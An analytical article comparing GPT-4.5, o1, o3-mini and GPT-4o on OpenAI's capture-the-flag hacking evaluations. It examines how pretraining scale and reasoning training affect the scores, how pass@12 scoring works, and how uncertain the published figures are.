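# GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o-series on hacking challenges: what the comparison shows about pretraining scale and reasoning training

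## Two ways of improving a model, and how OpenAI tested hacking skill

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on February 27, 2025. It was OpenAI's largest model up to then, and the last in a line of models that improved mostly by getting bigger. OpenAI already had a second line, the o-series, which includes o1 and o3-mini. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, and one of the tests is a set of hacking exercises. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the hardest group of exercises, while o1 solved 13% and o3-mini 21%.

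The comparison suggests that hacking skill comes from training a model to reason, and that size adds little. This may be right, but it assumes that the models differ only in these two respects, and OpenAI has published too little about them for outsiders to check. The results also depend on how OpenAI combines many hacking attempts into a single percentage, which is more complicated than it looks.

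### Pretraining and reasoning training

Every model in the comparison began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The result is called a base model. Its scale depends on the amount of computation used in training (usually called "compute"), the amount of data, and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. For years developers relied on scaling laws. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, describes these as empirical observations, rather than laws of physics, that models improved by a predictable amount with more parameters, data and compute.

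A base model only continues text, so developers train it further to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it to give answers that people prefer. Here, a non-reasoning model is one that has had only this further training. GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model, as is GPT-4o, the smaller model that most ChatGPT users had at the time.

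Reasoning training is a further step that also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise some goal. Here the goal is to make the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) lead to correct results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, says the model learns to notice and correct its mistakes, split a hard step into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI has not published the procedure in any detail, as *o1 a technical primer* points out.

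Those habits sound useful to a hacker, and there is some evidence that earlier models lacked them. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in hacking exercises, GPT-4o often began with a sensible strategy and could repair errors in its own code, but frequently failed to switch strategies when the first one did not work. (A system card is the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model.) The card describes these failures but does not test what would have fixed them, so it makes the reasoning explanation plausible in advance but cannot establish it.

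Reasoning models also use more computation while they work on a problem. This is called test-time compute, and it is separate from the computation used in training. OpenAI's figures for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, show how much it can matter. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts. All three o1 results came from the same model with different amounts of test-time compute. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and that the limits on scaling this kind of training differ substantially from the limits on pretraining.

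A gap between o1 and GPT-4.5 could therefore come from the extra training, from the extra thinking during the test, or from both. (GPT-4.5 is not entirely without test-time compute on a hacking exercise, since it can run a command, read the result and run another. It just has no training in long deliberation between those steps.)

In its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it advances capabilities by "scaling two paradigms: unsupervised learning and chain-of-thought reasoning". Unsupervised learning here means pretraining. According to OpenAI, more pretraining gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and leads it to invent fewer facts, whereas more reasoning training lets a model handle complex scientific and logical problems. In the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI places GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 under pretraining, and o1 and o3-mini under reasoning.

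This sorting records where OpenAI put its additional effort, but it can mislead because the models on the second axis were also pretrained. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that a model needs knowledge to build reasoning on and cannot "just learn reasoning from scratch". The open question is how much a model's hacking skill improves with much more pretraining, compared with a large amount of reasoning training on top of an ordinary amount of pretraining.

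### What is known about the models' sizes

Answering that requires knowing how large the models are, but little public information is available. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model, but Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported at launch that the company declined to give the model's size or the computing resources behind it.

The one number in the card is OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, that would mean getting the same result from a tenth of the computation, which describes efficiency, not size. Most commentators took it, or something like it, to mean ten times the compute. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, as writing that GPT-4.5 "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". Chen told Kantrowitz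 about the gains from an order of magnitude in training compute "and in efficiency improvements", which suggests that OpenAI counts better methods and more hardware together. If so, the raw increase in compute could be smaller than tenfold. The sentence containing the card's number originally began by saying that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for reasons that were unclear.

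Outsiders have estimated GPT-4.5's size and training compute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4's pretraining at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One way to get that figure is to apply a standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text), to reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters at a time and trained on 13 trillion tokens. Ten times that would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 2.5 × 10²⁶. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GPT-4.5*, splits the tenfold increase into five times the parameters and twice the data, and arrives at 5 to 7 trillion parameters in total, but warns of "big error bars". Kahn cites outside experts who thought GPT-4.5 could have 4 or 5 trillion parameters. None of these estimates rests on anything OpenAI released, and the first two both assume that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute.

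OpenAI has disclosed even less about the o-series. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions that two versions of o3-mini share a base model but does not name it. Many people assume that o1 started from something like GPT-4o. This assumption is reasonable, and the argument about hacking scores depends heavily on it, but OpenAI has not confirmed it in any of these documents.

OpenAI charges developers per million tokens, with a higher rate for output text than for input text, and larger models cost more to run. Willison compared most of the prices on the day of GPT-4.5's release. The figures for o3-mini come from *GPT 4 5 The end of scaling laws*, a page by Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools.

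| Model | Reasoning training | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | no | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| o1 | yes | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o | no | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| o3-mini | yes | $1.10 | $4.40 |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Compared with o3-mini, it cost about 68 times as much for input and 34 times as much for output. Price differences that large probably reflect model size at least partly, and OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its "largest model", so it is fairly safe to treat it as the biggest of the four.

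Prices can't take the comparison much further than that, because they include a profit margin of unknown size and depend on the hardware and on how well the company has tuned its software. According to Interconnects, GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 for input, GPT-4 Turbo followed in November at $10, and GPT-4o cost $2.50 by the time GPT-4.5 came out. Some of that fall came from smaller models and some from cheaper ways of running them, but the prices don't show how much each contributed. GPT-4.5 cost 2.5 times as much at launch as GPT-4 had, though it supposedly took ten times the compute to train. The input price of o1 was six times GPT-4o's. If price tracked size, o1 would have a much larger base than GPT-4o, which contradicts the usual assumption about its origins. More likely OpenAI just charged more for it, but that is a guess. A later OpenAI price list, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*,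 shows GPT-4.1 (no reasoning training) and o3 (a reasoning model) both at $2 for input. A marketing decision would explain that match as well as equal model size would.

GPT-4.5 also differs from GPT-4o in more than size. OpenAI says it combined the same sort of instruction and preference training used for GPT-4o with new supervision techniques, including methods for training large models on data derived from smaller ones. The launch announcement also mentions innovations in architecture and optimisation. Interconnects speculates that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 internally to help train its smaller models long before releasing it to the public. If so, the smaller models already have some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's pretraining, and comparing them with GPT-4.5 understates the benefit of scale.

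### The hacking exercises

OpenAI measures hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. These come from competitions in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text, called the flag. Recovering the flag solves the challenge, so an attempt is easy to mark by checking whether the string is correct.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used more than 100 publicly available challenges in five categories:

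- Web exploitation, where the flag is on a machine running vulnerable software and the attacker has to break in over the network.
- Reverse engineering, which means taking apart a supplied program to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
- Binary and network exploitation (hackers call it "pwn"), where the task is to find inputs that make a running program misbehave and give up the flag.
- Cryptography, where the flag is encrypted or a remote system guards it with cryptography.
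- Miscellaneous, for whatever does not fit elsewhere.

Each challenge had to come with a working environment and at least a rough solution guide. OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert then sorted the challenges by hand into three tiers of required skill: high-school, collegiate and professional. In the upper two tiers, a solution must chain together at least two steps of exploitation, and copying a textbook example must not be enough. Most of the high-school challenges meet these requirements too, but OpenAI notes in its o3-mini card that it waived them for this tier and does not use the tier to judge risk. By August 2025, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school results because the challenges had become too easy, but it kept the same criteria for the other tiers.

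The model works on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that security testers use, with common attack tools already installed. A harness passes the model's commands to that machine and returns the output, so the model can see the result and try again. OpenAI allowed o3-mini up to 60 such rounds in each attempt. The GPT-4.5 card gives no limit, and neither card states how many of the hundred-odd challenges belong to each tier.

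A low score may understate a model's skill for two reasons. First, OpenAI's result for GPT-4.5 is for the "post-mitigation" model, which has the safety training used at launch. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some harmful requests, and a model that refuses to attack a server will not find the flag on it, however skilled it is. Second, OpenAI describes its results as likely lower bounds, since better prompts or a better harness might improve them. This applies to all the models, but may not apply equally. A model with little practice at long tasks may gain more from a good harness than one that OpenAI trained to persist.

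Contamination is another concern because the challenges are public. People publish solutions to old CTF problems, and a model may have read them during pretraining. That would probably help the model trained on the most text. But GPT-4.5 did worst on the professional tier, so contamination from pretraining does not look like a good explanation for its deficit.

### From sixteen attempts to one percentage

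A language model's behaviour varies between attempts, so OpenAI has it try each challenge several times. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts (complete attempts) per challenge and reported pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

This scoring method is generous. If a model solves a challenge on 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 12 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. At a 10% success rate the chance is 72%, and at 1% it is 11%. The generosity makes sense in a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. It also means that a professional-tier score of 2% is very low, since on nearly all of those challenges the model would not be expected to succeed even once in 12 tries.

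Why run 16 attempts to report on 12? The usual method comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run n attempts, count the successes c, and work out how likely it is that a random selection of k attempts from the n would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The score for a tier is the average over its challenges.

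With n = 16 and k = 12, every selection leaves out four attempts. If the model succeeded exactly once, 4 out of 16 selections miss that success, so the challenge counts as 75% solved. If it succeeded twice, the chance of missing both is 4/16 × 3/15, or 5%, so the challenge counts as 95% solved. Three successes give 99.3%, and five or more give exactly 100%, because a selection can leave out at most four. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the model succeeded at all, and further successes add much less.

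Sixteen attempts is also rather few for this purpose. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists as an assumption behind the formula that n, the number of attempts, should be reasonably large relative to k, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) treats two to four times k as enough for a stable estimate. For pass@12 that would mean 24 to 48 attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that when k is close to the total number of attempts, the metric becomes so noisy that it can put models in the wrong order. The challenge with a 5% success rate has a true pass@12 of 46%, but a run of 16 attempts has a 44% chance of containing no successes and scoring zero. A single success gives a score of 75%, and more successes raise it further, so no run can score close to 46%.

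Averaging over many challenges reduces this noise somewhat. The noise is also much smaller on challenges that a model has practically no chance of solving, since it scores zero on them almost every time. This probably applies to GPT-4.5's result on the professional challenges. The scores of o1 and o3-mini are less certain because they include challenges that the models solve some of the time. The GPT-4.5 card describes how OpenAI computes confidence intervals for pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but not for pass@12.

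OpenAI's wording adds another uncertainty. The card describes the metric as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but if OpenAI applied the standard formula, it is unclear what "best" refers to. OpenAI may have taken the best 12 of the 16 attempts. Every challenge with even one success would then count as fully solved, and the figure would really be pass@16. Or it may have run several sets of rollouts with different prompts or harnesses and reported the highest-scoring set; the card mentions testing a variety of these. For o3-mini, OpenAI wrote only that the model had 12 attempts at each task.

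The choice between the first two readings matters little here. They differ most for a challenge with exactly one success, which counts as 75% under the standard formula and 100% under the best 12. Switching to the best 12 could therefore raise a score by at most a third, which would take 2% to 2.7%, well short of 13%. The third reading has no such limit, but choosing the best of several sets can only have raised GPT-4.5's score.

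### The missing fourth model

The test may be good enough to establish that GPT-4.5 did much worse than the o-series, but finding out why requires separating the effect of pretraining scale from that of reasoning training. To do that, a researcher would take a smaller and a larger base model, give reasoning training to a copy of each, and run all four versions through the same challenges.

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
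|---|---|---|
| **Smaller base model** | GPT-4o | o1, o3-mini (base models undisclosed) |
| **Larger base model** | GPT-4.5 | no published model |

OpenAI's models fill at most three of these cells. The o-series belongs in the top right only if its base models were about the size of GPT-4o. GPT-4o belongs in the top left by size, but its published result comes from an earlier version of the test, which had 172 tasks in four categories and allowed up to 30 rounds of tool use and 10 attempts per task. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional challenges in that version.

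If we assume, generously, that the conditions were close enough and use o1 for the top right, the three known scores are 1%, 13% and 2%. Reasoning training adds 12 points to the smaller model, and a larger base adds 1 point. If the two effects add, the missing model would score 13 + 1 = 14%. If they multiply instead, the larger base, which doubles the score from 1% to 2%, would also double the reasoning model's score, from 13% to 26%. With o3-mini in place of o1, the two predictions are 22% and 42%.

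Both accounts fit the three known scores exactly because each has three quantities to set (a starting level, an effect of size and an effect of reasoning). Telling them apart would require a fourth score. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a published 1% may stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and 2% for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. The "doubling" could therefore be anything from no increase to a fivefold one. If the effects multiply, this puts the predicted score for a larger o1 anywhere between 13% and 65%.

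If the effects of pretraining scale and reasoning training add, scale contributes about one percentage point on the professional tier, and the obvious reading of GPT-4.5's result is roughly correct. If the effects multiply, GPT-4.5's 2% is compatible with scale being very valuable to a model that has learned to reason. A large base model might hold a lot of knowledge about software and its weaknesses that it can't use in a multi-step attack until it has had reasoning training.

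OpenAI seemed to expect something closer to the second case. In the GPT-4.5 announcement, it wrote that such models would become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents", and Chen told Kantrowitz that the two paradigms "have feedback loops on each other". Interconnects cites a finding from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and from follow-up work to its R1 model, that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models. However, OpenAI had an interest in saying that its most expensive model would prove useful later, and the DeepSeek result did not come from this hacking test. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took the company's remarks as a hint that GPT-4.5 might become the basis of a reasoning model. OpenAI has not published a CTF score for any model it identifies as a reasoning model based on GPT-4.5.

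## GPT-4.5's published scores beside those of o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI published scores for all three tiers of hacking challenges, and GPT-4.5 looks much weaker on one tier than on the other two. In the table below, the o1 scores come from the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, December 2024), and the other rows from the system cards for GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Reasoning training | Attempts per challenge | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
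|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 | yes | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | yes | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |

The scores for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 are pass@12 results for post-mitigation models. GPT-4o's scores come from an older version of the test, so comparisons with them require more caution.

### Reading the scores by tier

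GPT-4.5 beat o1 by seven percentage points on the high-school challenges and by three on the collegiate ones. It trailed o3-mini by eight points on the high-school challenges and by five on the collegiate ones. It fell far behind both reasoning models only on the professional tier, the hardest of the three. If each tier counted equally, GPT-4.5 would average 23.7%, o1 24.0% and o3-mini 34.3%.

The collegiate tier is informative, though there is good reason to care most about the professional tier in a test meant to warn of dangerous abilities. Collegiate challenges must also require at least two chained steps of exploitation, and GPT-4.5 solved about as many of them as o1 did, so what GPT-4.5 lacks can't simply be the ability to carry out an attack in several steps.

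Each reasoning model solved the same share of the collegiate and professional challenges (13% for o1 and 21% for o3-mini), so the professional ones were apparently no harder for them. GPT-4.5 is the only model in the table whose score drops between the two tiers. The tiers reflect the skill a person would need, which may not match what makes a challenge hard for a language model. The professional challenges might involve more dead ends, for example, which models with reasoning training are better at backing out of. Or several of them might suit the o-series for some other reason, such as heavy mathematics. OpenAI gives no scores by category or individual challenge, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

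GPT-4.5 did better than o1 on the easier tiers, which counts against explanations that should have lowered its scores on every tier, such as refusals or a harness that suits it badly. GPT-4.5 does refuse harmless requests more often than o1. On OpenAI's standard set it complied with 71% of them, against 79% for o1. On XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous (one asks how to kill a Python process), it complied with 85%, against 92%. Refusals or a poor harness could still matter if they caused more trouble on professional challenges, through longer sessions or more alarming instructions, but OpenAI reports nothing that would show this.

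The GPT-4.5 card doesn't describe how the model failed, but OpenAI did describe the failures of the two earlier models. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that, besides sticking with failed strategies, GPT-4o often missed a key insight, carried out its plan badly, or printed files so large that they filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). For o1, OpenAI lists most of the same failures but writes that they happened "sometimes", and that the model often had good insights. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes a model more flexible, though it is a loose impression from OpenAI's staff rather than a count.

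### What the larger model gained over GPT-4o

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both non-reasoning models, so the difference between their scores is the closest measure these results give of the effect of pretraining scale. The table below shows each later model's score minus GPT-4o's.

| Gain over GPT-4o, in percentage points | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (larger, no reasoning training) | +34 | +16 | +1 |
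| o1 (reasoning training) | +27 | +13 | +12 |
| o3-mini (reasoning training) | +42 | +21 | +20 |

If o1's base model is similar to GPT-4o's, GPT-4.5 gained more over GPT-4o on the first two tiers than o1 did from its reasoning training. The professional scores strongly favor reasoning training over pretraining scale as a route to hacking skill, although the collegiate scores alone favor scale. GPT-4.5 scores lower than o3-mini, the newer of the two reasoning models, on every tier, though the gap is much smaller on the first two.

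The size of these gains depends on the GPT-4o baseline, which comes from the older test, but the order of the rows doesn't, because the same number is subtracted from each. The easiest difference between the tests to adjust for is the number of attempts. A model's chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is at most 1.2 times its chance in 10, so two extra attempts could have raised GPT-4o's high-school score from 19% to about 23% at most. Its collegiate score, which OpenAI rounded to zero, would have stayed below 1%.

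Other differences are harder to adjust for. GPT-4o had only half the rounds of tool use that o1 and o3-mini had, and the limit for GPT-4.5 is unknown. More rounds would help most with long challenges, and a better harness could have stopped GPT-4o from filling its context window with large files. OpenAI also changed the challenges, and the GPT-4o card doesn't mention the later requirement for at least two chained steps of exploitation. If that requirement removed easy challenges, the later test is harder and the table understates GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, but the table overstates the gain if the extra rounds and better software mattered more. The rise from 0% to 16% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but these differences make 16 points an unreliable measure of the improvement.

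Even in a perfect rerun, GPT-4o would be a problematic baseline because it was already much better than the original GPT-4. The forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that GPT-4.5 is very impressive compared with the GPT-4 of March 2023 and disappointing only compared with more recent models. It speculates that some of those models may have had about four times the original GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4o was one of them, and GPT-4.5 had ten times the original GPT-4's compute, then GPT-4.5 had only two and a half times as much as GPT-4o. A commenter on tmychow's essay adds that post-training has become more effective over the years, and possibly more focused on closely watched tests. That also makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale without access to the base models.

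### How much of the professional gap could be chance

OpenAI hasn't published the number of challenges in the professional tier, but the rounded scores give some clues. Under the standard formula for pass@12 with 16 attempts, a challenge with a single success counts as 75% solved, the smallest score above zero. In a tier of 30 challenges, that would come to 2.5%, so a published 2% implies more than 30. GPT-4o's 1% suggests a larger number, since one solved challenge rounds to 1% only if the tier has at least 67. However, that figure applies to the older set, and OpenAI may have removed professional challenges when it revised the test.

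We assume the tier has 47 challenges because all three percentages then correspond to whole numbers of solved challenges. The last column below gives exact 95% confidence intervals (Clopper–Pearson), which treat the 47 as a random sample of similar challenges.

| Model | Published score | Solved, out of an assumed 47 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 1 | 0.1% to 11% |
| o1 | 13% | 6 | 5% to 26% |
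| o3-mini | 21% | 10 | 11% to 36% |

The gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 would then be five challenges. Their intervals overlap, but checking for overlap is a crude way to compare two models that attempted the same challenges. It's better to look only at the challenges that exactly one of them solved. If the models were equally good, each of these challenges would be as likely to favour one model as the other.

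If o1 also solved the one challenge that GPT-4.5 solved, it leads five to nothing on the challenges that only one of the two models solved. If each of those challenges were equally likely to go to either model, the chance of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If o1 missed GPT-4.5's challenge, its lead is six to one and the chance is 12.5%. Neither result reaches the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for a gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini is stronger. o3-mini leads nine to nothing if it solved GPT-4.5's challenge and ten to one if it didn't, with chances of 0.4% and 1.2%.

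If there were twice as many challenges and the percentages stayed the same (2 solved by GPT-4.5, 12 by o1 and 20 by o3-mini, out of 94), o1's lead over GPT-4.5 would also pass the threshold. The chance of a gap at least that large between equally capable models would be between 0.2% and 1.3%. GPT-4.5 is very probably worse than o3-mini on this tier, but whether the scores alone show that it is also worse than o1 depends on the number of challenges, which OpenAI hasn't released. With 47 challenges, the gap between o1 and o3-mini could be due to chance, since the probability of one at least that large between equally capable models is between 12.5% and 45%.

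GPT-4.5's drop from the collegiate to the professional tier is harder to attribute to chance. If it had a 16% chance of solving each of 47 professional challenges, it would solve one or none of them only about 0.3% of the time, though this treats the 16% as exact, which it isn't. The three-point lead over o1 on the collegiate tier would amount to one or two challenges in a tier of 50, so it supports only the claim that the two models did about equally well.

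All these calculations treat a challenge as either solved or not, but the published scores also contain noise from the attempts themselves, which makes the comparison somewhat less certain. The challenges also changed slightly between reports. According to OpenAI, before testing o3-mini it updated a few challenges, under 10% of the set, to fix startup problems and other bugs, while the o1 scores came from slightly older versions. OpenAI presumably tested GPT-4.5 on the repaired versions too. Repairs usually make a challenge easier to solve, so they should have helped GPT-4.5 relative to o1 and can't explain why it did worse.

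OpenAI's confidence intervals, which are for single attempts (pass@1), show how much a model's score might change if it took exactly the same test again. OpenAI computes them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of attempts at random from the recorded ones and measures how much the score varies. Because the list of challenges stays fixed, the intervals leave out how much the score might change with another set of challenges of the same kind.

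That omission matters a great deal for a score near zero. If a model failed all 16 attempts at a challenge, every redrawn set of attempts also contains 16 failures, so the challenge adds nothing to the width of the interval. If GPT-4.5 had solved one of 47 professional challenges in one of 16 attempts and failed every other attempt, its pass@1 would be 0.13%, and the bootstrap would give an interval of roughly 0% to 0.4%. A different set of 47 challenges might easily include three or four that the model could solve, so that interval overstates the precision of the score. OpenAI warns in the GPT-4.5 card that the method can produce overly tight intervals for small datasets and for pass rates near 0% or 100%.

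### How people read the results in 2025

OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-4.5 performed "below that of o1, o3-mini, and deep research on most preparedness evaluations". Deep research is OpenAI's web research agent, and the preparedness evaluations test for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. On the hacking challenges, GPT-4.5 scored below o3-mini on every tier, but below o1 only on the professional tier. The exceptions also include some of the persuasion tests, where GPT-4.5 scored highest. For example, it got GPT-4o to say a secret codeword in 72% of games, compared with 24% for deep research without browsing. OpenAI was more upbeat in its launch announcement, writing that scaling the GPT line had contributed to improvements "across our evaluations". The two statements can both be true, because the first compares GPT-4.5 with reasoning models and the second compares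 it with its predecessors.

GPT-4.5 disappointed the press and many users. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement that name would have implied. Those expectations were very high, and a model can fall short of them and still be much better than its predecessor.

Karpathy's reaction, in the notes that Willison quotes, was milder. He wrote that "everything is a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to, and compared the experience with looking for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. He was describing ordinary prompts after a few days of use, though his remark is sometimes quoted as a measurement of the effect of ten times the pretraining compute. His impression doesn't carry over to the hacking test, where GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges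 and GPT-4o had solved 19%, which is more than a small improvement even allowing for changes in the test.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thought scaling to GPT-4.5's size had not produced a clear jump in the capabilities people measure, and admitted he had expected more obvious effects. He called the model "ahead of its time", meaning its value would appear once developers combined it with other advances, such as reasoning. He relied mostly on general benchmarks and his own use of the model. His description fits the professional scores well but not the collegiate ones.

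Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, responded in more detail in *On GPT-4.5*. He praised the model's knowledge and writing but advised readers not to use it for code or for anything that needs a reasoning model. He also described its safety ratings as a step down from the reasoning models, with cybersecurity falling from Medium back to Low. That is wrong for o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI also rated Low on cybersecurity, though he may have had deep research in mind. The gap between 2% and 21% on professional challenges made no difference to OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating.

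Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that OpenAI didn't do a very good job with GPT-4.5, and the scores can't rule this out. He pointed to Grok 3, where xAI had also used a huge amount of compute and got less than one might hope. Tal Delbari, whom he quotes, called GPT-4.5 "undercooked" and suggested that OpenAI had had much less time to refine it than it had spent refining GPT-4 and its successors. Mowshowitz disagreed. If Delbari was right, though, part of the gap on the professional challenges would come from rushed refinement, and a more polished GPT-4.5 would have scored higher without any reasoning training.

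Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as lengthening their timelines. Kokotajlo had moved his median date to 2028 and thought that an apparent slowdown in the gains from pretraining had influenced him, though his reasons were mostly others.

### The next dollar and the source of the skill

The most quoted verdict on pretraining came from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. In a post that thezvi reproduces, McGrew argued that because o1 beats GPT-4.5 on most problems, "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", and that plenty of easy gains were left in reasoning. Quoting only that argument makes him sound more dismissive than he was, because he also wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and would be worth more compute again once reasoning reached the same stage of diminishing returns.

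McGrew explained the argument at greater length in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its pretraining compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Each step also requires a new data centre, which takes years to build. Reasoning training, he said, was new, and laboratories could still improve it every few months.

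This is advice about where to spend the next dollar, and it is easy to mistake for a claim about where a model's skill comes from. A simple formula shows why the two can differ. Suppose that skill depends on pretraining compute P and reasoning-training compute R like this:

skill = a × log₁₀(P) + b × log₁₀(R)

Here a is the skill a model gains from ten times more pretraining, and b is the skill it gains from ten times more reasoning training. If P and R are the amounts of compute the company has already spent on each, a little more compute adds skill in proportion to a/P when spent on pretraining and b/R when spent on reasoning training. Suppose a is ten times b, but P is a hundred times R. The next dollar then adds ten times as much skill if it goes to reasoning training. McGrew could therefore be completely right about the 2025 budget even if most of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

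The formula assumes that the two contributions add. If they multiply, neither accounts for a fixed share of the skill, although we can still ask which one additional spending should go to.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI gave priority to training after the pretraining stage because additional compute brought better returns there. It argues that practical constraints also mattered, because OpenAI couldn't readily expand this later training to GPT-4.5's scale at the time, and combining it with so much pretraining would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments. OpenAI's choice of the more efficient way to improve a model is evidence about its budget, but it is weak evidence of how much each kind of training contributed to a hacking score.

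Some commentary in 2025 addressed where the skill comes from. Mowshowitz replied to McGrew that the two kinds of scaling "bring largely distinct benefits", at least as companies currently carry them out. He also quotes Nathan Labenz, who concluded that a small model can learn to reason effectively but that broad knowledge of the world requires a large one. On that view, o3-mini does well on hacking because the challenges depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.

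McGrew offered a reason why pretraining might not supply this kind of reasoning. He told Sequoia Capital that the text a model learns from mostly records finished work, while the thinking that led to it stayed in people's heads. A model therefore has to discover for itself how to think through a problem, and reasoning training gives it the chance. He wasn't talking about hacking, but the idea applies there too. A published solution to a CTF challenge usually describes the steps that worked and leaves out most of the failed attempts. A model trained on thousands of these solutions could know many techniques and still be poor at deciding when to give one up.

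This would explain GPT-4.5's 2% on the professional tier. It fits the collegiate results less well, because those challenges also take several steps, yet GPT-4.5 did as well as o1 despite having no reasoning training. The explanation could still hold if collegiate challenges follow familiar patterns that a model with enough knowledge can recognise, while professional ones require searching for a solution. That is plausible, but checking it would require reading the attempts, which OpenAI has not published.

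## How o1-preview's scores changed between reports

OpenAI tested o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in different months and changed the test between them. Its several published scores for o1-preview show how much that can matter. o1-preview is an early version of o1 that came out in September 2024 alongside o1-mini, a faster model. The first three rows below come from the card OpenAI published with those two models, and the last comes from the card it published with o1.

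| Report | Model tested | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| December 2024 | o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% |

On the professional tier, o1-preview's score rose by 4.8 points between the near-final and final versions of the model, and by another 8.7 points between the two reports. The second increase is about four-fifths of the 11-point gap between GPT-4.5 and the higher-scoring o1 on that tier, which reasoning training is supposed to explain.

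### What OpenAI may have updated

In the December card, OpenAI wrote that its results "differ slightly" from the September ones "due to updated evaluation methodology". But the score on the collegiate tier rose from 0% to 25%, which is a large difference, and OpenAI didn't say what it had updated. Both cards describe more than a hundred challenges in the same five categories, with 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use.

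Repairs to the challenges probably explain part of the rise. OpenAI fixed startup problems and other bugs in under 10% of the set before it tested o3-mini. If that figure covers all repairs since September, they can barely account for the change on their own. o1-preview gained at least 7 points on every tier, and therefore at least 7 points across the whole set, so nearly every repaired challenge would have had to go from failed to solved. Assuming the set has 47 professional, 24 collegiate and 30 high-school challenges, the gains come to about 12 challenges out of 101, or more than 10%.

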